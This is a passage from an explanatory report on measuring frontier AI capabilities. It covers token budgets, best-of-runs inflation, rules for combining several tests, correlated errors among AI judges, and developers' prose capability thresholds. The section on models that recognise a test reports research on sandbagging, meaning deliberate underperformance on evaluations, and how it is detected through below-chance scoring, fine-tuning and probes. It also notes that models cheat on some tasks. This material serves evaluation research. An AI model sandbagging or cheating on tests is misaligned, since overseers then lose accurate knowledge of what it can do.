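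On SWE-Bench Pro, some of the levelling off may come from faulty tasks, since a larger budget doesn't let a model reliably pass a test that rejects correct solutions. OpenAI estimates that 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. If that also holds for the 100 tasks in the study, 70% of them are sound, which is close to the 70.1% that the models solved on average when the researchers split the full budget over ten separate attempts.

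Resubmission raised scores on every benchmark, but the gain could depend on feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, it added 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was correct and 9.3 when it did not. A hacker normally gets this kind of feedback, because a break-in either works or fails. Someone asking for medical advice usually doesn't get it, and may act on a wrong answer even if the model also produced a right one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the attempts without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench.

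### When a score is still rising

McFadyen and colleagues count a score as still rising if, at the end of the budget, it is growing by at least one point per tenfold increase in tokens. Since 2 is about 10^0.3, the last doubling of the budget has to add about 0.3 points. This threshold is low, because each model made 860 attempts on Terminal-Bench and three successes in the second half of the budget would meet it.

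When a test has a cut-off, how fast the score rises with more tokens is more informative than whether it rises at all. Suppose a model has scored 58% when its token budget runs out, and the cut-off is 60%. If its score rises by 12 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, roughly the average gain on FrontierMath, it needs only about 50% more tokens to reach the cut-off. If its score rises by one point, it needs 100 times as many. An evaluator would have good reason to extend the test in the first case but little reason in the second.

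A curve can also flatten for different reasons. The curves for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview both levelled off on The Last Ones, but Sonnet had probably reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

A fixed token budget limits performance most on long tasks. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour and billions for a week. One task, The Last Ones, would take a person about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

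Time horizons depend strongly on the token budget. For the strongest models on AISI's short hacking tasks, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimated 80% horizon from about 2 hours to 14. With a cut-off anywhere between those figures, the larger budget would move a model to a higher level. The 14-hour figure is partly an extrapolation because, according to AISI, the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours. The larger budget also made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens.

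A test for a misuse threshold should use a budget, as well as software, that a relevant attacker could afford. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an attempt limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, which almost any attacker could afford. Testing costs the evaluator much more, since running each of the 200 hacking exercises ten times at $10 an attempt would cost $20,000.

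The same post describes a model whose success rate might rise from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million. If every attempt used its full budget, a success would take an average of 40 million tokens with short attempts and 167 million with long ones. Twenty-five independent short attempts would use as many tokens as one long attempt and have a 72% chance of at least one success. That figure would not hold if the 5% came from a few easy tasks that the model always solves. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens, and repeating shorter attempts may never solve tasks like these.

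Evidence is mixed on whether to spend a large budget on one long attempt or several fresh ones. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models gain less from being restarted, and on FrontierMath three of them did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compared the quality of agents' work at budgets of up to 100 million tokens and found that fresh sessions eventually brought larger gains than continuing an old one. An evaluator who wants to measure the most a model can do should try both approaches.

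### Typical and best-case performance

Typical performance is what a model achieves on an average attempt under ordinary conditions. Best-case performance is what it can achieve with enough resources and help with obstacles unrelated to the skill being tested. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks are poorly suited to measuring best-case performance. Evaluators can't afford to spend thousands of dollars on each of several hundred tasks, and they can't have a person step in whenever a website blocks the model.

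They propose running a few long tasks in real settings and reading the records closely. In their first trial, they asked an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple breathing-exercise app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent wrote and submitted the app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People intervened five times. Four interventions were due to Apple's rules or a software crash, while the fifth was avoidable, because the agent had lost track of login details it already had. An automated test might have scored any of these obstacles as a failure.

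The run cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on building and submitting the app. Almost all the rest paid for the agent to keep checking whether Apple had replied. A $100 limit would probably have stopped the agent long before approval, even though it would have done nearly all the work by then.

A single success is weak evidence of how often an agent would succeed. If it has a 5% chance of completing a task, about one evaluator in 20 will see it succeed on the first try. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend reporting success rates over many attempts, or per dollar, where evaluators can afford it. They also note that results may differ more between runs than between models, so single runs are a poor way to rank models.

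Whether a capability level should reflect a model's best or typical performance depends on the threat, as does the choice of success bar. Best-case performance matters more if attackers can retry in private, while typical performance matters more if one mistake would expose them. A framework that refers only to "the model's score" leaves this choice to the evaluator.

### Is a score only a lower bound?

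People who want low cut-offs often argue that a test score is only a lower bound on ability. Any real test uses limited effort, and more effort can reveal ability that the test missed, so a score below the cut-off does not show that the model lacks the capability.

There is good evidence that a larger compute budget raises scores on some kinds of task. On FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and the hacking tasks, models solved some problems so late in a run that a smaller budget would have stopped them first. The evidence is weaker for HealthBench, where every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code. Correlations between effort and score are less convincing evidence. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) found that coding agents scored higher in runs that used more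 of their compute budget, but notes that agents may keep working because a run is going well.

Every test limits compute or effort, but the limit may not have affected the result. On Terminal-Bench, about a third of the attempts without feedback ended because the model ran out of tokens. On the other four benchmarks, at least 92% ended because the model kept repeating an answer. More tokens would have helped those attempts little, although a different scaffold might have helped. Readers often can't check whether a limit mattered, because 42 of the 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues reviewed didn't report a token limit.

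If both premises hold, a low score can be strong evidence of inability, but not proof. Suppose that before the test there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous capability, and that models without it never reach the cut-off. If a small budget lets only half of the capable models reach the cut-off, a low score reduces the probability to one in three. If a large budget lets 95% of them reach it, a low score reduces the probability to about 5%. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, evaluators should assign the higher level whenever the probability is above 10%. The same low score therefore justifies the lower level after the large-budget test but not after the small-budget one.

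A more serious objection is that a score can exceed the model's ability, and then it isn't a lower bound. As Kapoor and colleagues point out, a task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough for developers to train on, and benchmark questions often leak into training data. Suppose a model can solve 55% of the hacking exercises unaided but has memorised the answers to 25 of the 200. Its expected score is (25 + 0.55 × 175)/200, or 60.6%, which is above the 60% cut-off. Cheating can also inflate a score, as METR's disputed runs show.

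These errors can occur in the same test. A model that scored 58% might have scored 65% with a larger budget and 52% without the leaked answers. The lower-bound argument is sound only if the tasks are valid and new to the model, the model did not cheat, and the score is given with an allowance for luck.

### The best of ten runs

Keeping the best of several runs inflates a score even when every run uses the same scaffold. Suppose a model with a true success rate of 55% is run ten times, each time on a fresh set of 200 exercises. The standard error of each score is 3.5 points. The highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard errors above the centre, so the expected best score is 55 + 1.54 × 3.5, or about 60.4%, which is above the 60% cut-off through luck alone.

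| Number of runs | Expected best score | Chance that at least one reaches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0% | 8% |
| 2 | 57.0% | 15% |
| 5 | 59.1% | 33% |
| 10 | 60.4% | 55% |
| 20 | 61.6% | 80% |

If all ten runs use the same 200 exercises, their scores vary less. With the proportions in Miller's example, the expected best score is about 59.4%, so the inflation is smaller but still large enough to matter near a cut-off.

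Giving a model ten tries at each exercise is different from running the whole test ten times and taking the best score. If a model breaks into a machine on its seventh try, an attacker can use that result. But a run that scored 60.4% by luck gives an attacker nothing beyond what the other nine runs provide.

In practice, evaluators usually choose among different prompts or scaffolds, some of which are better than others. Suppose the true success rates of ten set-ups average 55%, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, about the same as the measurement error. The best score will then average about 62.6%, and the true rate of the set-up that achieved it will average about 58.8%. Half of that set-up's apparent advantage over the average is real, but its true rate is still below the cut-off.

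The remedy is again to retest the chosen set-up on fresh exercises. Its new score will average 58.8%, because the luck that helped it get chosen does not carry over.

When fresh tasks are scarce, the evaluator can split the available ones, choose the set-up on one part and score it on the other. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose fixing a shortlist of candidate set-ups, then repeating this with many splits and averaging the results. In their experiments on MMLU-Pro, reporting the winner's score instead could change the conclusion about whether a tuned prompt was better than the default. The winner's score can be much too high when the choice rests on few tasks. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), systems repeatedly revised their own instructions and kept the versions that scored well. Their reported gains were too high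 by an average of 10.8 points with the smallest sets of selection tasks and 1.8 points with the largest.

Choosing the top model from a leaderboard has the same effect. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate that the leading scores on 14 benchmarks were between 0.09 and 3.86 points too high. Two systems shared the lead on SWE-bench Verified with 79.2%, which their correction lowers to 78.3%. A regulator that used the leader's published score as a cut-off would therefore tend to set the bar slightly too high, and a new model as capable as the leader would usually miss it.

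### Models that recognise a test

A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Kapoor and colleagues told their agent about the evaluation, partly because hiding it from capable models is becoming impractical. They argue that awareness matters less for capability tests than for tests of a model's intentions, since a model that completes a task has shown that it can. This is right about successes, but if a model fails a test it recognises, the evaluator has to consider whether it was trying.

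Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse than one can. AISI found that models can sometimes do this when a prompt tells them to, but this doesn't show that they do it unprompted. Sandbagging causes a systematic error in a measured capability level, as broken tasks do, so adding more exercises would not remove it.

*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried on AI models a method that clinical psychologists use to detect patients who fake poor memory. On a test with four options per question, someone who knows nothing should score about 25%. With 200 questions the standard error is 3.1 points, so a score of 15% would be very unlikely unless the person recognised the right answers and avoided them. But when the researchers told small models to underperform, the models favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. The method would also miss a model that scored 58% when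 it could have scored 65%, since both scores are far above chance.

Testers can also train the model further and see whether its score rises. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones. Training the underperforming models on a single correct demonstration of the task consistently restored their full performance, while better prompts did not reliably do so. *The Elicitation Game* found that prompts could recover hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but that only further training worked on a programming task.

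Training sometimes raised the scores of the honest models too, so a higher score after training does not prove that a model was holding back. This matters a lot to someone investigating deception. It matters less to someone assigning a capability level, who needs to know what the model can do, whatever the reason for its first score. That person does need to know whether the training revealed the skill or taught it. One demonstration is unlikely to teach much, but thousands might. Even a newly taught skill is relevant if attackers could train the model the same way, as they can when a developer publishes the weights.

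Evaluators can also read a model's written reasoning or use probes, small programs that look for signs of deception in the model's internal activity. According to a survey in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), probes give different results on different models and often fail on kinds of deception they were not built to detect. The experiments with trained or prompted models have a similar weakness, because a model that learned to underperform for other reasons might respond differently to the same checks.

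Current practice puts more emphasis on avoiding low scores, whatever the cause. AISI uses a checklist for elicitation experiments that includes a baseline, a pilot study and precautions against leaked data. It also tests models at several budgets and is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", beyond which extra compute no longer lets models complete harder tasks. NAAIMES (2026), an international network that publishes guidance for outside evaluators, includes elicitation experiments in its recommended process for running a test.

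## Rules for combining several tests

An evaluator who runs five tests but has to assign one capability level needs a rule for combining the results. Suppose five hacking tests each have a cut-off of 60%, and a model scores 72%, 62%, 61%, 55% and 40% on them (invented numbers). The level depends on the rule:

| Rule | The model gets the higher level if | Level in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Average | its average score is at least 60% | lower (58%) |
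| All | every score is at least 60% | lower |
| Any | at least one score is at least 60% | higher |
| Majority | more than half of the scores are at least 60% | higher (three of five) |

Doctors face the same choice when they combine diagnostic tests. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* calls the "all" rule conjunctive and the "any" rule disjunctive, and describes a majority rule as combining the two. With three tests, a majority means positive results on the first and second, the first and third, or the second and third.

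### How each rule fails

Suppose that five tests have independent errors, and that each test, used alone, detects the capability in 90% of models that have it and raises a false alarm for 5% of models that don't. Under the "any" rule, a model without the capability gets the lower level only if all five tests are right. The probability of that is 0.95⁵, or 77%, so the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 23%. Under the "all" rule, a model with the capability has to reach the cut-off on every test, so detection falls from 90% to 0.9⁵, or 59%.

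| Rule | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 90% | 5% |
| Any of five | over 99.99% | 23% |
| All five | 59% | under 0.001% |
| Majority of five | 99.1% | 0.1% |
| Average of five | 99.8% | 0.01% |

The last row assumes that scores follow a bell curve. For a single test with these error rates, the cut-off is 1.64 standard errors above the typical score of a model without the capability and 1.28 standard errors below the typical score of a model with it. Averaging five independent tests shrinks the standard error to 45% of its single-test value, so the same distances become 3.7 and 2.9 standard errors.

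The average does slightly better than the majority because it uses the size of each score, whereas a majority vote counts 59% and 5% equally as fails. But one faulty test can distort the average. If a model scores 65% on four tests and 0% on the fifth because the harness crashed, its average is 52%, below the cut-off, but it still passes the majority vote by four to one.

These figures favour the average and the majority because all five tests measure the same capability. If each test covers a different route to serious harm, a model that scores 90% on one and 40% on the others may be dangerous, although its average is only 50% and it passes only one test. Only the "any" rule gives it the higher level. If the tests cover five steps that are all necessary for an attack, the "all" rule is the right one. In Irregular's account of threat modelling, several combinations of skills can each make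 an attack possible, which leads to a mixed rule such as "both A and B, or C alone".

An evaluator who needs the "any" rule can reduce its false alarms by raising the cut-off on each test. Keeping the overall false-alarm rate at 5% with five tests requires a rate of 1% on each, which means moving each cut-off from 1.64 to 2.32 standard errors above the typical score of a model without the capability. Raising the cut-offs also causes more misses, so a model with only one of the five dangerous skills would get the higher level 74% of the time instead of 92%.

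Real tests are rarely independent. *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components* analysed three exams taken by 147 medical students. Its statistical model predicted 4.9 failures on the written exam in internal medicine, 3.0 in clinical chemistry and 1.9 on the practical exam. If students had to pass all three, it predicted 7.8 failures, and seven students actually failed. The prediction would have been about 9.6 if the results were independent, but it was lower because weak students often failed more than one exam.

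Some limits on the error rates hold however the tests are correlated. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* gives them for two tests, and the same reasoning extends to five. The "any" rule's false-alarm rate can't exceed the sum of the separate false-alarm rates, which is 25% here. The "all" rule's miss rate can't exceed the sum of the separate miss rates, so its detection rate is at least 50%. If the five tests always err together, either rule has the same error rates as a single test.

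Between these limits, the result depends on how strongly the errors are correlated, as *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* explains. With two tests that each have 90% detection and 5% false alarms, the rates are:

| | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Any: detection | 99% | 94% |
| Any: false alarms | 9.8% | 6.9% |
| All: detection | 81% | 86% |
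| All: false alarms | 0.3% | 3.1% |

Positive correlation makes both rules behave more like a single test, which reduces both the benefit and the harm of each rule.

### What averaging gains when errors are correlated

Let each of *k* tests have an error with variance *σ*², and let the errors on any two tests have a correlation of *r*. The variance of their sum is *kσ*² from the tests separately, plus *rσ*² for each of the *k*(*k* − 1) ways of taking one test and then another. The average is the sum divided by *k*, so its variance is the total divided by *k*²:

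variance of the average = *σ*² × (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

With five tests, the multiplier is 0.2 if *r* is 0, so the standard error falls to 45% of its value for a single test. If *r* is 0.6, the multiplier is 0.68 and the standard error falls only to 82%.

| Correlation between errors | Standard error with 5 tests | With 20 tests | With unlimited tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 22% | 0% |
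| 0.2 | 60% | 49% | 45% |
| 0.6 | 82% | 79% | 77% |

The last column is the square root of *r*. If each test's error is the sum of a part shared by all the tests and a part specific to that test, *r* is the fraction of the error variance that comes from the shared part. Averaging reduces only the test-specific part. An evaluator who uses one scaffold for all five tests, for instance, introduces shared error if that scaffold happens to suit the model, because it raises all five scores together.

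If the total error on each test has a standard error of 3.4 points, the model with a true success rate of 62% will fall below a 60% cut-off on a single test 28% of the time. The average of five tests will miss the capability 10% of the time if the errors are independent and 24% of the time if they are correlated at 0.6. With that correlation, running five tests instead of one lowers the miss rate by only four percentage points.

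Rearranging the formula gives the number of independent tests that would be equally precise, *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Five tests correlated at 0.6 are about as precise as 1.5 independent ones.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how correlated errors are among AI judges, the language models that grade answers in many benchmarks. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The main data set had 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people, and the most common human label counted as correct. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges. Adding judges with the same average correlation could not raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

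A majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, almost the same as the best single judge (71.8%). A simulation with independent judges predicted about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. More elaborate ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between predicted and actual accuracy. But two thirds of the items came from groups with medium or high disagreement among people, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose. The judges' errors could be less correlated on questions with a definite answer.

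*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found somewhat less overlap in a panel of ten open-weight judges, which were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. Using models from different families did not remove the shared errors. Two judges that differed only in their random training seed had errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. An evaluator therefore gains less from adding a second copy of a judge than from adding a different model.

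A theorem in *Odds Law* (2026) gives a further limit on majority voting. If a shared cause of error makes each voter more likely to be wrong than right in some situations, adding voters makes the majority almost certain to be wrong in those situations. If such situations make up 10% of cases, the error rate of a very large panel can't fall below 10%.

### A bias that every test shares

A shared random error might push a model's scores up on one occasion and down on another. Weak elicitation nearly always pushes them down. If it lowers the score by *b* points on every test, the average is also *b* points too low, because *k* copies of *b* divided by *k* is still *b*. The average squared error of the combined score is then

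*b*² + *σ*² × (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

Averaging more tests reduces random error but not a bias that all the tests share. With a shared bias of 5 points and independent random errors of 3.5 points per test, the typical error is 6.1 points with one test, 5.2 with five and 5.0 with an unlimited number.

The table shows each rule's chance of assigning the higher level with five independent tests, each with 200 exercises and a 60% cut-off. The middle column is for the 62% model when poor elicitation reduces its expected score to 57% on every test.

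| Rule | True rate 62% | True rate 62%, all scores 5 points too low | True rate 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Average | 90% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Majority | 86% | 5% | 0.4% |
| Any | over 99% | 66% | 33% |
| All | 19% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

With the bias, moving from one test to an average of five raises the miss rate from 80% to 97%, because averaging reduces random error but not the bias. The "any" rule detects the capability more often, but only because random error has five chances to push a score over the cut-off. It also assigns the higher level to a third of models with a true rate of 55%, even though those models lack the capability.

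A better remedy is to vary how the evaluator runs the tests. If a stronger scaffold removed the bias from two of the five tests, the bias in the average would drop from 5 points to 3. The evaluator would also see a difference between the two groups of scores, a sign of a problem that would stay hidden if all five tests used the same weak scaffold.

### When tests agree because they share a method

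Psychologists have also studied this problem. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed measuring several traits, each by several methods, and correlating every pair of measurements. A questionnaire about anxiety and one about ambition might give similar results because some people tick extreme answers on any questionnaire. Comparing questionnaires with each other would not reveal this, but comparing them with ratings by people who know the subjects might.

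Their design looks for two patterns. Measurements of the same trait by different methods should agree, which is convergent validity. They should also agree more closely than measurements of different traits do, which is discriminant validity. This second requirement is harder to meet when the different traits are measured by the same method.

An evaluator could apply the design to two capabilities, hacking and biology, with two methods, a multiple-choice quiz and a set of long tasks with tools. Suppose the scores of many models gave these correlations (invented numbers):

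| Pair of tests | What they share | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking quiz and hacking tasks | capability | 0.4 |
| Hacking quiz and biology quiz | method | 0.8 |
| Hacking quiz and biology tasks | neither | 0.3 |

Scores on the hacking quiz predict scores on the biology quiz much better than they predict performance on hacking tasks. The hacking quiz mostly measures something the quizzes share, such as skill at eliminating wrong options. A similar result on a second hacking quiz would be weak evidence about hacking, because the biology quiz gives a similar result too.

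A second test adds less evidence when its errors are correlated with those of the first. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a capability, and each test detects the capability 90% of the time when it is present and gives a false alarm 5% of the time when it is absent. One result below the cut-off reduces the probability to 9.5%. A second reduces it to 1.1% if the tests' errors are independent, but only to 6.4% if the errors have a correlation of 0.6. If the two tests always err together, the probability stays at 9.5%.

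Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted Campbell and Fiske's approach to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias or refusal of harmful requests. After leaving out eight benchmarks that were saturated or gave unreliable rankings, they compared how the rest ranked the models.

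Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as closely as with one another. Safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly, and the correlations for refusal, bias and safety detection were frequently near zero or negative. BBQ, a popular test of social bias, agreed better with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks when the researchers scored it by accuracy. A model can fail a BBQ question because of prejudice or because it doesn't detect that the passage lacks the answer.

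For reasoning, comprehension and refusal, Desai and colleagues also compared how well a shared concept and a shared score format predicted agreement between tests. The formats were multiple choice, free text marked by exact match, and free text marked by an AI judge. In a regression on both factors, shared format had a coefficient of 0.275 and shared concept 0.138. When they grouped the formats into AI-judged and all others, shared format had a coefficient of 0.526, and shared concept no longer predicted closer agreement.

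This is weaker evidence than a full multitrait-multimethod design would provide, because nobody built these benchmarks to measure every concept in every format. The analysis also did not remove the effect of differences in models' overall ability, which make almost all capability benchmarks agree. Weak agreement between safety benchmarks does not prove that they are bad, since a word like "bias" covers several different things. An evaluator who combines five benchmarks marked by the same AI judge should still assume that their errors are correlated until someone has checked.

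### Two triggers for systemic risk

Combining tests of different things can also broaden what a classification covers. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), another outside study for the JRC, proposed a "dual-trigger" framework for deciding which models pose systemic risk under the EU AI Act. One trigger is high general capability, measured by capability benchmarks. The other is a demonstrated tendency to cause particular harms, measured by safety benchmarks. The argument for a second trigger is that a model well behind the frontier may still help with a cyberattack, and a very capable model may not behave dangerously.

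Vanschoren writes that the classification could rest on "a combination" of the two, which could mean "and" or "or". Under "and", a frontier model with good results on the safety benchmarks would escape the extra duties. That would be hard to reconcile with the Act, which requires a model with high-impact capabilities to be classified as posing systemic risk. Under "or", the second trigger can only add models, which fits the stated aim of catching those that capability benchmarks miss, but a false alarm from either trigger would be enough to classify a model.

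To limit costs, the study recommends two tiers. In the first, every model takes inexpensive capability tests and some tests for manipulation and loss of control. A model is generally exempt from further testing if it is below the capability threshold and raises no red flags, unless its developer intends it for a sensitive field. In the second tier, models above the threshold and those meant for high-risk uses take more demanding safety benchmarks. The description of this tier does not mention models below the threshold that raised a red flag, so a regulator would have to decide what happens to them.

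The first tier resembles an "any" rule, since either kind of warning prevents an exemption. But if a model must fail both tiers to be classified as risky, the full sequence works like an "all" rule. If each tier detects 90% of dangerous models and their errors are independent, the two together detect 81%. Setting the first tier's threshold low enough to detect 99% would raise the combined detection rate to 89%, but would also send more harmless models to the second tier.

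The two triggers may also overlap. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks labelled ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were related more strongly to capability benchmarks than to one another. A second trigger based on such benchmarks would partly repeat the first. The tests in the second tier should therefore target specific harms, as Vanschoren recommends, and should be checked to confirm that they add information beyond the first trigger.

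### One index, two sets of grades

EuroSafeAI, a research group that studies AI risk, publishes an index that lets readers change the rule for combining tests. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The index uses 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, grouped under the four systemic risks in the EU's Code of Practice. It mainly measures how models respond to harmful requests, so a high score means a safer model. There are 15 grades, from F− to A+.

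Each item appears in its original form, in four altered forms and in a simulated workplace scenario. The original does not count towards the grade because models may have seen it in training. The average view takes the mean of two scores, one for the altered forms and one for the scenarios. The worst-case view applies an "all" rule to each item by taking its lowest score across the five graded conditions, then averages these minimums across items.

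Emmerson and colleagues give both scores for 18 models. They do not state the boundaries between grades, but the published grades fit 15 equal bands of 6.67 points. With those boundaries, all 18 models get a lower grade in the worst-case view. One drops by two grades, ten by three, four by four and three by five. The table shows some of them:

| Model | Average | Worst case | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
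| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.9 | 73.2 | A to B |
| GPT-5.6 Luna Pro | 85.6 | 68.5 | A− to B |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.4 | 50.3 | B to C |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4 | 35.8 | B to D+ |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.3 | 30.8 | B− to D |
| Mistral Small 4 | 44.8 | 16.2 | C− to F+ |

Only five of the 153 pairs of models swap places between the average view and the worst-case view, so the two views usually agree on which of two models is safer. But the choice of view matters for a rule with a fixed cut-off. If a framework required extra safeguards for any model scoring below 60, two models would need them in the average view and 11 in the worst-case view.

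Part of the drop comes from taking the minimum. If a model independently gave a safe answer 90% of the time in each of the five conditions, its average would be 90% and its worst-case score would be 0.9⁵, or 59%, even if the wording made no difference. Running one wording five times would show how much of the drop is due to chance. Some altered items also test something different. A human rater judged that 83% of a sample still tested the original harm. If that rate held independently for all five conditions, about 60% of items would have at least one version with a changed meaning.

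Worst-case scores still show differences that averages miss. Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 8B have almost the same average score, but Llama's worst-case score is 14 points lower. For misuse risks, where someone can reword a refused request until the model complies, the worst-case score is more relevant than the average.

Readers can also choose how much a model's capability counts. If *s* is the safety score, *c* is the model's score on the Artificial Analysis index and *w* is the chosen weight, the combined score is *s*^(1−*w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*. Suppose one model has a safety score of 73 and a capability score of 55, and another has 60 and 20. With no weight on capability, the first ranks as safer. With a weight of one half, the order reverses, because the first scores 57 and the second 69. Unlike a dual trigger joined by "or", this formula lets low capability make up for unsafe behaviour.

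Averaging across different risks can hide even more. In an earlier, separate index on EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* page, GLM-5 scores 73, 96, 0 and 82 on four dimensions. Its overall score of 63, a C, matches their plain average. Six other models with a C also score below 3 on the third dimension. Either all seven have a serious weakness or the test didn't work properly on them, and readers can't see either problem from the overall grade.

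### A single level or a profile

Examples like GLM-5 support reporting a profile of separate results instead of a single score. Costa (2026) makes a wider case for profiles in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, an audit of public evidence on AI progress up to 12 August 2026. Costa identifies 16 kinds of measurement, including training resources, reliability, dangerous capabilities and results in real workplaces, and concludes that none can replace the rest. A measure of workplace productivity may be realistic but hard to attribute to one model, while a test of a dangerous capability may be very important even if scores on it don't rise with general ability. A single number would hide these differences and the uncertainty in each measurement.

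The audit also found that 52 of its 71 quantitative results (73.2%) come from METR's time-horizon programme. Costa squares each source's share and adds the squares, which gives 0.542. The inverse is 1.85, so the 16 sources provide about as much diversity as two equal ones. Shared tasks and a shared analysis can cause the same kind of correlated error as a shared scaffold. The audit is not a census, so the exact share depends on which 62 AI systems Costa chose. It also concerns forecasts more than capability levels, although both depend on comparing a measurement with a threshold.

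The reply to Costa is that a decision, such as whether to release a model, needs one answer. Vanschoren treats classification under the AI Act as a trigger for duties, but accepts that a single number can't describe a model's whole risk. Five yes-or-no tests can produce 32 combinations of results. Unless a framework specifies which level each combination implies, someone will have to choose a rule after seeing the results, which invites the motivated reasoning that fixed thresholds are meant to prevent.

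The two positions are compatible if the profile serves as evidence and each rule applies to only one decision. Costa objects to a universal score, but asks forecasters to state their target and threshold in advance. A developer could publish every test result and also fix an "any" rule for requiring stronger security, because one dangerous skill may be enough. It could use an average to compare progress between models. Outsiders could then check whether another rule would change the level. Many developers instead let experts weigh the profile as a whole. This can account for a broken test or an unusual model, but it makes the rule harder to inspect.

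## Expert judgement on thresholds written in words

The main developers define their capability levels in prose, describing what a model could do or could help someone do. No benchmark measures that directly, so experts usually have to judge whether a model's test results, taken together, meet the description.

### How developers word their levels

The table paraphrases definitions from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025), Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2026) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025).

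| Level | What the model could do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (cyber) | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice |
| OpenAI, Critical (cyber) | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
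| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Significantly help more capable groups, such as teams with expert support, to make novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes |
| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift | Give enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to add severe expected harm |

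OpenAI's Critical level involves harder targets and less human help than High, so a model at Critical has almost certainly passed High. Anthropic's two levels, CB-1 and CB-2, differ in the kind of weapon and in who gets the help, so a model that sped up trained biologists' work but was little use to a beginner might be closer to CB-2 than to CB-1. Google DeepMind's definition refers to expected harm, which makes it partly a risk threshold.

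Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds on its early-warning tests. A model that passes one might reach the capability level itself before the next round of testing, so the threshold works as a guard band that also allows for future progress. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for cyber uplift, but the company judged that the model had not reached the level. An evaluator who treated the alert threshold as the level would have graded the model too high.

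Using any of the kinds of test that the Frontier Model Forum describes to judge whether a model has reached a capability level defined in words relies on an assumption. Comparing a new model's benchmark scores with those of a model already considered safe assumes that general ability tracks dangerous ability. Testing a skill that most would-be attackers lack assumes that experts have correctly identified what stops those attackers. Simulating an attack assumes that the simulation resembles a real one.

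### What "cannot rule out" does

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and carry out multi-step tasks, and treated it as High in biology and chemistry. In that domain, High means a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* quotes the company as saying that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this but had turned on the safeguards for High as a precaution.

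The test results were mixed. On one biology benchmark, Agent answered four of ten questions correctly, compared with 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier model o3. With only ten questions, a 95% interval for Agent's true success rate runs from 12% to 74%. On some other benchmarks, Agent did about as well as o3. Experts thought Agent could help users substantially, particularly those who already had laboratory experience, but the threshold concerns novices.

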